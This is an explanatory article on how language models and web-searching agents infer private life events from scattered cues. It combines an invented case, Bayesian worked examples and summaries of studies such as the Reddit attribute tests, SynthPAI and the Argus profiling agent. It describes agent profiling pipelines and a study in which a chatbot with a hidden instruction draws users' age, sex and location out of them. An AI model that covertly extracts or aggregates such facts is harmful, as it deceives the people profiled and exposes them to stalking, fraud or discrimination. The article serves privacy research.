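# How language models infer private life events that people have not disclosed

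## What it means to infer a private event

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns language and a great deal of general knowledge from enormous quantities of text. Given scattered information about a person, it can also infer things the person never stated, such as a separation, a pregnancy or a serious illness. Friends, colleagues and detectives have always made such inferences. Software can now make them in minutes, at little cost, and about people no one would have paid a detective to investigate.

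Dorota is an invented physiotherapist in her late thirties who separated from her husband in March. By October she has told only her sister and one friend, and nobody has announced the separation. Every summer for nine years she posted holiday pictures of the whole family, but this year's show only her and her son. Her running club's autumn results list her under the surname she used before she married. Her sister commented under a photograph of a half-painted kitchen that the new place suits her. Dorota also didn't post about her anniversary this May, as she used to each year.

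None of these traces mentions a separation, and each has an ordinary explanation. The husband may have taken the photo, the club secretary may have copied an old membership form, the kitchen may belong to a new clinic, and plenty of couples stop posting about anniversaries. Yet anyone who reads all four together will begin to wonder whether the couple has separated, and a language model that receives all four may well offer separation as its best guess. That guess could be wrong. The traces might look much the same if Dorota's husband had taken a job abroad and she had rented a smaller flat.

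*Disclosure* is a person's own act of telling a fact, to one recipient or to the public. Dorota, for example, has disclosed the separation to only two people. *Inference* is reaching a fact about a person from other facts, without anyone having stated it. A *life event* is a dated change in a person's life, such as a separation, a pregnancy or a diagnosis. A *cue* is a piece of available information that makes a private fact more or less likely without stating it. Probability determines how much a cue should change a guess. A single cue is weak evidence. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, point out that a campus gate in a photograph does not prove that someone studies there, and that a train ticket does not establish where someone lives.

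*Aggregation*, also called the mosaic effect, is joining pieces of information that reveal little singly and more together. To build a test of it, Peng and colleagues studied public accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote, then created 50 synthetic users with 500 posts and 1,569 images, and planted private facts in them. Only 8% of those facts appeared explicitly in a post. Another 29% were implicit, and 63% emerged only when an observer connected several posts. These shares reflect the test's design and do not estimate how often real accounts leak private facts. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies AI systems that work together and shows that their individually safe responses can reveal sensitive attributes when combined.

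Someone has to collect Dorota's four traces before anyone can join them. A model in a chat window works on whatever the user pastes into it. An *agent*, a language model that takes many steps by itself using tools such as web search, can both collect the traces and join them. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents answered intrusive questions about consenting volunteers as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost.

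### Memorised facts, published facts and anonymous accounts

People often mistake inference for memorisation. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and those passages can contain personal details. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific training examples, and inference as its ability to derive hidden or sensitive attributes from the input it receives. A model needs only general knowledge of what couples do to guess at Dorota's separation, even if its training data contained nothing about her.

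*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) made the difference between inferring a personal fact and recalling it central to the subject. It was the first comprehensive study of how well pre-trained models infer personal attributes from text. It opens with a forum comment complaining about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had no record of the commenter but placed them in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. Staab and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised the Reddit comments in their main experiment, and found no memorisation beyond a few common web addresses and quotations.

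Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, so a developer can reduce the risk by cleaning that data. Inference works on any text a user supplies, including a post written that morning, so removing a person from the training data does not prevent it. Researchers have studied memorisation more than inference. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of them and inference of personal attributes for 5.8%.

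Finding a fact that somebody has explicitly published is also different from inferring it. If a local newspaper had printed a notice of Dorota's divorce, or if her sister had written openly that the marriage was over, a model that found the sentence would be searching, not inferring. (The sister's sentence would still not be a disclosure in the sense used here, since Dorota did not write it.) Mireshghallah and Li give the example of a web-searching version of ChatGPT that found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a page's code. Few people would have looked there, but the name was written out, so the model did not have to deduce it.

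A search can return an outdated page or a page about a namesake, and a reader can check it by opening the page. An inference can be false even when every page it draws on is accurate and about the right person. People can ask for a published statement about them to be removed, but Dorota's running club has published only a list of finishing times, so there is no statement of the inferred event to remove. In practice an agent will often search and infer in one run, looking up the surname in the results and then drawing a conclusion from it.

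To identify the owner of an anonymous account, an observer starts with the posts and looks for a name, whereas Dorota's observer already has her name and wants to know what has happened to her. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes identification as profiling the unknown person from their posts, then matching the profile to a known identity.

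Inferring a private event and identifying an anonymous author are still related problems, because people going through a life event often turn to online spaces where nobody knows them. For *Separate Online Networks during Life Transitions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had recently been through a life transition about why they used networks separate from the people they knew. Stigma was one reason a transition was hard to discuss with those people. Suppose Dorota had written about her separation under a pseudonym on a support forum. Anyone who identified her as the author would learn of the separation without having to infer it, because she had already disclosed it to readers who did not know who she was.

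### How an event differs from an attribute

Haimson, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *The major life events taxonomy*, surveyed 554 people in the United States and identified 121 life events in 12 categories. Liakata, Hills and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted that list to label 350 Reddit posts. They began with 21 kinds of event but had to merge them into eight broader categories (one of them "none") because some kinds were too rare to test. Rarity is a general difficulty with events, since everyone has an age and a home town at every moment but only a few people are going through a separation in any given month.

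Much of the early evidence on what models can infer concerns attributes, meaning lasting characteristics. Staab and colleagues tested eight: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Relationship status comes closest to Dorota's case. But in their set-up, a model gives a value for each attribute, such as *location: Melbourne*, without a date. "Married" was the right value for Dorota for nine years and became doubtful one day in March. Testing only for the value does not show whether a model would detect the change, or how soon.

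More text usually makes it easier to infer an attribute. Ten years of remarks about the same trams and the same football club, for example, all suggest one city. But when an observer is trying to infer an event, most of the older material is misleading. Nine years of family holidays are good evidence of a marriage, and an observer who weighed every photograph equally would conclude that Dorota is happily married. The useful evidence is the change from her own usual pattern. A missing anniversary post is informative only because she used to write one, and the same silence from a man who never mentions his wife online would not be.

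*Analyzing the Engagement of Social Relationships During Life Event Shocks* (2023) treats romantic breakups, crimes, the death of someone close and unexpected job loss as shocks, and collects Twitter users' social interactions around the time of each one. The study had to filter out tweets about events long past and events in other people's lives. Anyone inferring events in a stranger's life can make the same mistakes, such as treating a two-year-old breakup as recent or attributing a friend's breakup to the person who wrote about it.

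A dated event may take place over months or years rather than on a single day. Corvite, Zhang and Haimson (2022) describe life events as processes that differ in how predictable they are, how long they last and how much readjustment they demand. Dorota and her husband might have decided to separate in January, lived apart from March and signed the divorce papers the following year. A pregnancy follows a fairly fixed course and becomes visible without anyone announcing it, while an illness may have no clear beginning or end.

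Many events are also secret only for a while. The study *What life events are disclosed on social media* compared about 14,000 Facebook posts, written over a year by 256 participants, with the life events that the same people reported to the researchers. Participants were more likely to post about positive and anticipated events, and less likely to post about significant, recent or intimate ones. So the events people keep off social media tend to be ones they are still living through, and they may just not have posted about them yet.

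It therefore matters who learns first. Dorota means to tell her son's teacher, her employer and her mother-in-law, probably in that order and certainly after she and her husband have agreed on what to tell the boy. If a colleague guesses correctly in April, she permanently loses control over who finds out when. The same guess a year later would reveal nothing new. The order and timing of disclosure rarely matter in this way for an attribute such as a birthplace, and a test that scores only whether an answer is right does not measure them.

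### Where cues come from

Some cues come from the person's posts. According to Peng and colleagues, the public can observe a post's captions, pictures and time, as well as the region label that the platform attaches to it. The time and region label are *metadata*, information about a post rather than its content, and users seldom think of them as something they have shared.

Friends and family also reveal information about a person. *From an Authentication Question to a Public Social Event* (2022) examines how public birthday wishes on Twitter can reveal a date that banks and websites have used to check identity. The person being congratulated usually cannot directly control what others reveal, and may not realise how far it spreads. Parents do this to their children too, which researchers call *sharenting*. Liakata and colleagues collected 1,901 posts from public Facebook groups where sharenting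 is likely to occur. Their categories of risky detail include a child's health and a disruptive home life, and posts about the latter also reveal something about the parents.

Institutions record facts about people for reasons unrelated to their private lives. Employers list their staff, clubs print results, schools photograph sports days, and registries record the changes the law requires them to. Dorota's running club, for example, wanted to publish race times.

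Two of her four traces came from what she wrote or did not write, and the other two came from other people. Being careful would have helped her less than one might expect, because she could not have stopped the club, might not have seen her sister's comment for days, and left one of the cues by not posting.

Many people could use such knowledge. A suspicious or controlling partner may want to know about a pregnancy or a new relationship, an employer may want to know who is likely to take leave, and an insurer may want to know who has fallen ill. Advertisers want to know when a household splits in two and needs a second set of household goods. Fraudsters look for people who are lonely, grieving or newly in charge of their own money. Lermen and colleagues worry about governments unmasking dissidents and journalists, and about criminals building detailed profiles of their targets for personalised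 scams. Many of those who ask will be merely curious, such as an old classmate, a neighbour or somebody's new boyfriend.

*Practical obscurity*, a term recognised in United States law, is the protection that public information has because finding and combining it takes effort. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models erode this protection mainly by reducing that effort, since a skilled investigator would also recognise the signals their system uses.

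## How a model gets from cues to a guess

A language model can interpret all of Dorota's traces together in a single step. A user gives it a text, such as several years of one person's posts, and a question about that person. The model writes its answer a word or so at a time, drawing on the text and on patterns it learned in training. The answer is often a ranked list with the most likely explanation first. An agent repeats this step many times, searching and checking in between.

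The patterns include a lot about how people live. Staab and colleagues illustrate this with invented comments, modelled on real ones, that imply a personal fact without stating it. In one, the writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade. Children in the United States start first grade at about six, so the writer was born around 1963 and was about 60 when the study came out. In another, a writer from Switzerland mentions obligatory service after the school-leaving exam. Only men have to serve there, so the writer is probably a man.

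A side experiment in the same study isolated this background knowledge. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fields, such as income and area, from each of 1,000 US census records of foreign-born New York residents, and asked it to predict another field, such as place of birth. GPT-4 clearly beat a method that always picks the most common answer. For place of birth, income and sex, it almost matched a conventional program trained on about 100,000 similar records, though it had received no such training. It had no text written by these people, so it was relying on general statistics about who lives where and earns what.

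Writing style also gives clues about the writer. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, converted more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. For every trait tested, the classifiers did better than always guessing the most common group. Sex, age and being from the United States were easier to predict than personality. A forum's topic was a poor guide to which traits could be predicted from its members' comments. For example, members' sex was not especially easy to predict in forums about feminism. The results show that ordinary comments contain these clues, but Agarwalla and Sayer did not test whether a chatbot uses them without being asked.

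### Weighing cues with Bayes' rule

A plausible explanation can still be improbable. How probable it is depends partly on the *base rate*, meaning how common a fact is in the relevant population before anyone considers any cue. It also depends on each cue's *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more often the cue occurs when the fact is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds. If 5% of a group have some fact, one person in twenty has it and nineteen do not, so the odds are 1 to 19. The rule is then a multiplication:

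odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the fact, E for the cue, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

In a made-up example, Ines belongs to a group in which 5% are pregnant. An observer has three cues about her, with likelihood ratios of 4, 3 and 5. Together they multiply the odds that she is pregnant by 4 × 3 × 5 = 60, from 1:19 to 60:19. This gives a probability of 60/79, or 76%.

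Multiplying the three ratios like this is valid only if the cues are independent. Among pregnant women, and separately among women who are not pregnant, having one cue must not make the others more or less likely. Real cues often aren't independent because they share a cause. If Dorota's husband had asked her to keep him off social media, that would explain both the holiday photos and the missing anniversary post, even if their marriage were intact. An observer who has already noticed the photos therefore learns less from the missing post than one who hasn't.

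Suppose Ines's second cue largely repeats the first in this way, and adds a factor of only 1.2 once the observer has taken the first into account. The combined ratio falls to 4 × 1.2 × 5 = 24, the odds become 24 to 19, and the probability drops to 56%. The cues look the same to a reader either way, but an observer who counted the second one in full would be 20 points too confident.

It helps to restate 56% as a count of people. A combined ratio of 24 could mean, for example, that 60% of pregnant women show all three cues and 2.5% of other women do. Only tests on real pregnancies could supply the true rates. In a group of 10,000 with a base rate of 5%, an observer who flags everyone with all three cues gets this result:

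| | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three cues (flagged) | 300 | 238 | 538 |
| Lacks at least one (not flagged) | 200 | 9,262 | 9,462 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 238 women are *false positives*, people about whom the system wrongly inferred the fact in question. *Precision* is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, here 300 out of 538, or 56%. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 300 out of 500, or 60%.

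Now suppose the observer applies the same rule to a group of 10,000 in which only 0.5%, or 50 women, are pregnant. The rule flags 30 of them, but it also flags about 249 of the other 9,950, so precision falls to about 11%. The drop comes entirely from the change in population, since the cues are as strong as before. A user who pastes in a stranger's posts rarely tells the model which population the stranger belongs to. Life events are rare, so low base rates like this one are normal.

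A ranked list can leave out all of this. Suppose the right probabilities for Dorota's traces were 40% for a separation, 25% for a change in her posting habits, 20% for a husband working abroad and 15% for everything else. Separation would top the list even though it was more likely false than true.

### When the cue is something missing

Under Bayes' rule, a silence is a cue like any other. The observer compares how likely the silence would be if the event had happened with how likely it would be otherwise. Suppose Dorota had a 10% chance of skipping her anniversary post while happily married and a 90% chance after separating. Her missing post then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A friend of hers posts about his anniversary roughly every second year, so his silence might be 50% likely if all is well and 95% likely after a separation, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio is 1 for a man who never mentions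 his wife online, because he would be silent either way.

The model can detect the missing anniversary post only if the text includes earlier years. If a user pastes in only this summer's posts, nothing shows that Dorota usually marks the date. She may also have posted about it to a smaller circle this time, or the observer's copy of her account may have a gap in May. If she has been posting less about everything since the spring, the missing post adds little evidence beyond that general decline, and its ratio should shrink for the same reason as Ines's second cue.

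### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

Statistical inference from harmless traces is older than today's language models. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States, an average of about 170 each. They compressed the table of who had liked what into 100 components, each a broad pattern of taste. They then fitted a statistical model to predict each attribute, taking the correct answers mostly from the volunteers' profiles, surveys and test scores. The attributes included age, sex, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, religion, politics, personality, intelligence, drug use and relationship status.

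For attributes with two possible values, accuracy was how often the method could tell apart two people picked at random, one from each group. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 95% for African Americans and white Americans, 93% for men and women, and 88% for gay and straight men. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had links to explicitly gay groups, so predictions of sexual orientation relied mostly on likes that seemed unrelated to it.

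Two of the attributes are close to life events. Relationship status (single or in a relationship) scored between 65% and 73%, and Kosinski and colleagues suggest that it was harder to predict than sex or ethnicity because it changes over time. Whether a volunteer's parents had separated before the volunteer turned 21 had the lowest score of all, 60%. Reading these scores as precision makes the method look better than it is, because each comparison takes one person from each group, however rare one of the groups is, and so ignores the base rate.

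Kosinski's method needed volunteers with known answers for every attribute it predicted, but a pre-trained language model does not. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 sets of 100 tweets from a 2018 research competition on guessing an author's sex. GPT-4 was right for 90.2% of the authors, while the best specialised program in the competition reached 82.2% on a similar set.

For their main experiment, the researchers sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with a total of 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They read the profiles and labelled whatever they could infer about the eight attributes, scoring each label for certainty and difficulty. They then gave nine models each person's comments and asked for three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models did better than smaller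 ones, with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 reaching 51% and the 70-billion version 66%. The labelling took two people 112 hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,250. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

Some of this accuracy would not carry over to detecting an event, and the 95% figure in particular is weak evidence of how well a model would answer a yes-or-no question. Sex had two possible answers in the test, so a model that listed both was certain to include the right one, and relationship status had only four (none, in a relationship, married, divorced). Those two attributes made up about 40% of the labels.

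GPT-4 got relationship status right 91.5% of the time, but the researchers had rated 150 of the 168 relationship labels in the two easiest of five difficulty levels. When a second person relabelled about a quarter of the data, the two mostly agreed, but their near misses included a case where one chose "divorced" and the other "no relation". The test also scored only labels that the human readers were fairly sure of. It included no profiles where the right answer was that the text did not indicate a status, so it did not cover the cases that would produce false positives.

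An observer can also elicit new text by talking with the person. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out each user's age, sex and place of residence. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these details. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time.

The researchers did not publish the Reddit profiles because they belonged to real people. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a replacement called SynthPAI. They wrote profiles for 300 invented people, had language models comment as them in 103 discussion threads, and checked the resulting 7,823 comments by hand. In a test, 40 participants distinguished these comments from real ones with 51.9% accuracy, barely better than chance.

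GPT-4 again did best of 18 models, with 76% accuracy. It scored 79.2% on relationship status, about 12 points lower than on the real profiles. The researchers attribute much of the overall drop to real people sometimes stating their age or home town, which the invented people were told not to do. So some of the accuracy on real Reddit profiles came from reading disclosures, and SynthPAI is the better measure of inference.

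Scores on SynthPAI have since risen. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) reports scores between 68% and 84% for eight models. Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download and run, scored highest at 83.7%. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) report in *GraphProfiler* that GPT-4o scored 88.7% using the direct method from the Reddit study. They counted an answer as correct if it was compatible with the truth, such as an age range that contained the real age, so the gap between 76% and 88.7% overstates the progress. But these models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

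GraphProfiler traces each guess back to particular posts, which shows how much text the guess depends on. It scored slightly lower, at 86.7%. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the SynthPAI posts that GraphProfiler had cited, GPT-4o recovered the attribute 58.2% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the same number of posts picked at random. In real Reddit histories, where one person may have written hundreds or thousands of comments, the cited comments typically made up about 3% of the total. A guess can therefore depend on a few remarks that their author may have forgotten.

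Some evidence suggests that family matters are still harder for newer models to infer. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) scored the inferences that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking made about people from their conversations with it. The model's inferences earned one of the top scores in 90% of cases for the languages a person used, 67% for where the person lived, and 45% for the make-up of the person's family.

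### Where models misjudge linked facts

The tests so far check whether a guess is right, but not whether the model weighed the cues properly, and language models do not work through Bayes' rule unless something makes them. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related skill in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*. They gave models real Reddit posts and chatbot conversations and asked how many people in the world would match all the personal details in each. A good answer requires combining several probabilities that depend on one another. An estimate counted as correct if it was within a factor of five of a reference answer that annotators had worked out from published statistics.

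The best conventional approach, OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning step by step, succeeded for 59.1% of the texts. One of its mistakes involved a writer who had mentioned being autistic and having social anxiety. The model put the share of people with social anxiety at 10%, but among autistic people it is about 50%. About a quarter of the step-by-step errors that the researchers analysed came from ignoring links like the one between autism and social anxiety.

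The researchers' own method, BRANCH, makes the model lay out a *Bayesian network*, a map of which facts depend on which others. The model then estimates each probability separately, given the facts it depends on, and a small program multiplies the estimates. This raised o3-mini's success rate to 72.6%. The gain came mainly on texts with four or more personal details, where the rate rose from 55.5% to 74.2%. The model's weak point had been combining statistics. When asked for one percentage at a time, o3-mini was off by 16.6% on average, which is less than the typical margin of error in the census figures the researchers used.

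Counting how many people fit a description differs from judging whether a hidden event has happened, and newer models may combine probabilities better than o3-mini did. But the mistake is the same one that raised Ines's 56% to 76%. Dorota's four traces are linked in similar ways, so a model that treats them as separate evidence will sound more certain than it should.

Zheng and colleagues also ran BRANCH five times on each Reddit post with GPT-4o. The averaged answers were correct 86.1% of the time when the five estimates were close together, but only 48.6% of the time when they were far apart, so a wide spread is a useful warning sign. Someone who asks a model once and gets a fluent explanation doesn't see that spread.

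### Forecasting an event and detecting one

Forecasting an event means estimating the chance that it will happen, while detecting it means judging that it already has. Dorota's age, the length of her marriage and her having a child all affect how likely she was to separate in a given year. None of these changed when her husband moved out, so they could support a forecast but could not reveal the separation. The holiday photos did change because of the separation, so they are useful for detecting it. In Bayes' rule, a forecast supplies a base rate adjusted for one person's circumstances, and the traces left by the event supply the likelihood ratios.

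Language models can learn a lot about which life events tend to follow others. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted an open Mistral model to the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey that has run since 1984. They wrote each life as a dated list, using 20 kinds of events, including new jobs, marriages, births, separations, diagnoses and death. They tested the model on people who were not in its training data.

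In the forecasting test, the model was given each life up to a random point and had to predict the next event. It named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, and the right kind at the right age 35.3% of the time. XGBoost, a standard statistical method that uses no language model, reached 58.2% and 15.0%. The language model's advantage was mostly in timing, but even when it had the right kind of event, it was off by more than a year on average. The model was also told that another event followed, and many next steps in a life are almost fixed, like leaving military service after entering it.

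Liu and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to detection. They deleted events from a life history without marking the gap and asked the model to fill them in. It identified the kind of event correctly 83.0% of the time and placed it 3.5 years from the true date on average. It recovered the ends of schooling and military service in more than 95% of cases, because the rest of a life is organised around them, but changes in relationship status were much harder. When the researchers inserted a false event into someone's history, the model found it 93.9% of the time. False marriages and divorces were the hardest to spot, since they can plausibly happen at almost any point in an adult life.

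So the general shape of a life helps least with the kind of event Dorota is keeping quiet about. An observer would have to rely on the cues the separation left behind, which would be far messier than the survey's yearly records. LifeSentence also produces one predicted life at a time, with no reliable probability attached. Liu and colleagues consider it critical to measure that uncertainty before anyone applies such a model to individuals. Until then, nobody can use its forecasts as the base rate in a calculation like the one for Ines.

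## How agents collect and join signals from many sources

Information about Dorota is scattered across her own account, her sister's comment and a running club's results page. An agent can search all of these itself, and can use what it finds in one to decide what to look for in the next.

Suppose an agent finds a couple's holiday photographs from this summer, and the husband is in none of them. The couple may have separated, or he may have taken a job abroad. To choose between these hypotheses, the agent needs evidence that is much more likely under one than the other (in Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio far from 1). For example, an August post in which the couple celebrate moving house together would count heavily against a separation. A model that answers once, using only what the user pasted in, cannot search for such a post. If the agent searches and finds no evidence of this kind, it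 should keep both hypotheses open.

Staab and colleagues gave their models a fixed list of eight attributes and text that people had already screened. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of the risks that language models pose, points out that real activity includes much that has nothing to do with anyone's private life, and that an attacker doesn't always know beforehand which sensitive facts it contains. An agent can decide what to look for as it reads.

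### Reading profiles and joining sources

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, tested whether models with web access can read live profiles. They created 48 accounts on X for invented people and posted 30 tweets written by a language model to each. They kept the accounts private until the test, then made them public for a day and gave the models only the account names. X suspended 21 accounts, which left 27.

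GPT-4o, o3 and a small open Llama model all retrieved material from the profiles and inferred age, sex, political leaning and socioeconomic status with moderate to high accuracy. The accounts were too new to be in any training data, so the models were not recalling these people.

When a profile contained little information, the models relied on the person's name and picture, which biased their guesses about sex and politics. The bias largely disappeared in a second test on 1,384 real survey participants with more active accounts. People sometimes post less during a difficult year, and a model may then base its guesses on what it expects of people with their name and face.

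*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups exposed facts by how much work it takes to reach them. A keyword search finds facts that somebody has written down. A language model can also infer a fact from the context of a single source. The facts that are hardest to reach appear in no single source, and an agent can find them only by combining several.

Dorota's surname belongs at that deepest level. A reader who knows her only by the name on the results page will see nothing odd in it. The name becomes a cue only when compared with an older source that gives her married name.

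### Keeping a guess open

Peng and colleagues measured how much it helps to keep an uncertain hypothesis open instead of settling it at once. Their benchmark, SopriBench, has 50 invented users. For each user, a language model wrote a hidden profile of 28 attributes, including home address, marital status and health, then chose which attributes to leak and scattered the clues over ten ordinary posts. The benchmark contains 781 leaked facts, about 16 per user, and the clues to most of them are spread across two or more posts.

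The researchers also built a system, Argus, to find these facts. Argus first skims all of a user's posts and records what it sees without drawing conclusions. It then proposes hypotheses and stores each one with its evidence and a level of confidence. Next, it takes one hypothesis at a time and gathers more evidence, and a separate verification step checks whether that evidence is genuine, relevant and strong enough. Argus then accepts the hypothesis, drops it or leaves it unresolved. New evidence can reopen an unresolved hypothesis. Argus stops when another round would change nothing or when it has used up its budget.

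The agent joins these signals in an *evidence graph*, a network that links posts to pieces of evidence and evidence to the hypotheses it supports. Every conclusion can then be traced back to particular posts. An accepted hypothesis can also serve as evidence for another, so one wrongly accepted guess can support several more.

In one example, a photograph shows the name of a housing estate, but several cities have an estate with that name, so Argus leaves open where the user lives. A later picture contains text that identifies the city, and it suggests that the user lives on the estate and was not just visiting. Argus then returns to the first picture and accepts the hypothesis that the user lives there. A simpler agent with the same tools noticed both clues but never connected them, and its final profile was vague about where the user lived.

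### Scoring how much a guess exposes

Counting correct answers would treat the right city and the right street as equal successes. Peng and colleagues therefore introduced the Privacy Exposure Score, which considers two things about each leaked fact. *Granularity*, from 0 to 1, is how specific a correct guess is, and a wrong guess gets 0. *Sensitivity*, from 1 to 5, is how much harm exposure could do to this particular person. The score is:

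exposure score = sum of (granularity × sensitivity) / sum of sensitivity

Here is a made-up user with only two leaked facts:

- Hobby, sensitivity 1: the system finds it exactly, so granularity is 1 and the product is 1.
- Home address, sensitivity 4: the system finds only the city, so granularity is, say, 0.5 and the product is 2.

The system scores (1 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 0.6, although it was at least partly right about both facts. A system that missed the hobby but found the exact address would score 4/5 = 0.8 with half as many correct answers.

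Besides the full system, the researchers tested simpler methods and *ablations*, which are versions of Argus with one part removed. The table shows results for some of them. "Facts matched" is the share of leaked facts that a system got right at any level of detail.

| System | Facts matched | Exposure score | Exposure score, cross-post facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, text only, one pass | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
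| Single agent with tools | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Argus without the evidence graph | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Argus without the hypothesis step | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Argus without verification | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Argus scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the single agent, the best of the existing approaches. The gain was largest for facts that required joining clues across posts. For facts visible in the text of one post, Argus scored 0.65 and the single agent 0.60. Without the evidence graph, Argus's score on cross-post facts fell from 0.56 to 0.38, about the level of the single agent. Part of Argus's advantage may come from making more model calls, about 46 per user compared with about 8 for the single agent.

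Removing verification raised the share of facts Argus matched from 71% to 74% but lowered its exposure score from 0.55 to 0.50. Without the check, Argus accepted plausible guesses with weak support, and many of these were correct only in general terms.

The benchmark probably understates the value of verification, because it does not penalise false claims. A wrong answer and no answer both score zero, and the score covers only the facts that the researchers planted. If a system invented an illness for a healthy user whose profile leaked nothing about health, its score would stay the same. So 0.55 does not measure the share of Argus's claims that were true, which is what matters most to someone like Dorota.

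SopriBench is also tidier than real accounts, which are full of coincidences, because the researchers checked that every planted clue was present and visible enough to support the inference. Most of the 28 attributes are lasting ones, and the score for marital status does not depend on when it changed. The benchmark is good evidence that keeping hypotheses open helps a system join scattered clues, but it does not test whether a system can detect an event such as a marriage ending in March.

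### When other people do the posting

Some people post nothing, so the evidence about them has to come from others. Chen and colleagues describe universities, employers and community groups as unwitting enablers. They see no privacy problem in an item they post if it isn't sensitive by itself, so they have little reason to take it down.

Friends can expose more than organisations do, because they respond to the event itself. In *Analysing Privacy Leakage of Life Events on Twitter*, Keküllüoğlu, Magdy and Vaniea (2020) collected about 635,000 tweets from four months of 2019 that used one common phrase to congratulate another user. A program that groups texts by vocabulary sorted about 59,000 of them into 12 kinds of life event, including births, marriages, surgery and mental health. About 51,000 of these mentioned exactly one person, which made it fairly clear whose event it was. About 4,000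 of those, or 8%, mentioned someone with a protected account, whose own tweets only approved followers could read.

Most of the 51,000 were replies, including 97% for both surgery and mental health, compared with 83% for marriage, where people more often offer congratulations without being prompted. When someone with a protected account tweets about an operation, only approved followers can read the tweet, but anyone can read a friend's reply from a public account. An outsider sees only the reply and has to infer the rest. Deleting the original tweet does not remove the reply, which only the friend can delete.

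The people concerned did not seem to mind much. Among those with public accounts whom the researchers could check, 62% had liked the tweet about them. But liking a friend's good wishes doesn't mean someone has considered that strangers might read them years later. The study provides little evidence about separations, since people rarely congratulate each other on one. The researchers also did not label the tweets by hand, so they could not measure how often the program assigned the wrong event.

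Ordinary messages to a person are revealing too, even when they mention no event. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, trained classifiers on tweets directed at people and compared them with classifiers trained on the people's own tweets. The share of correct answers was:

| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | The person's own tweets | Tweets sent to the person |
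|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52% | 75% | 80% |
| Religion | 63% | 72% | 74% |
| Diet | 51% | 56% | 63% |
| Extroversion | 65% | 65% | 67% |

Age was the exception, as people's own tweets predicted it better than the tweets they received. Most of the gain came from the first few correspondents, and it flattened after about 20. Messages from closer friends were better evidence of gender and age, but not of religion, diet or personality. Predictions of extroversion from friends' messages barely beat guessing. Everyone in the study had received at least 100 of the tweets the researchers collected, and someone who never posts might not receive that many.

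Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, asked how much an observer could learn about a person with none of that person's own data. They studied 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each one mentioned most. For each user, they estimated the *predictability* of the user's tweets, meaning how often an ideal method could guess the next word correctly. Average predictability was about 53% using the user's own past tweets, and tweets from eight or nine contacts were enough to match it.

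Bagrow and colleagues extrapolated to many more contacts and estimated that accuracy could reach at most about 61% from the contacts alone and 64% with the person's own tweets added. They therefore report that 95% of the achievable accuracy is available without the person's data. They conclude that, in principle, an observer could profile someone who has left the platform.

The 95% figure is for predicting words, not life events. Much of that predictability also has nothing to do with friendship. When the researchers replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the ceiling was still 51%, because everyone writes the same language and comments on the same news. They also identified each person's contacts from that person's own mentions, which a non-user does not provide. The result therefore supports only the claim that friends' posts contain information about a person beyond what strangers'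 posts do.

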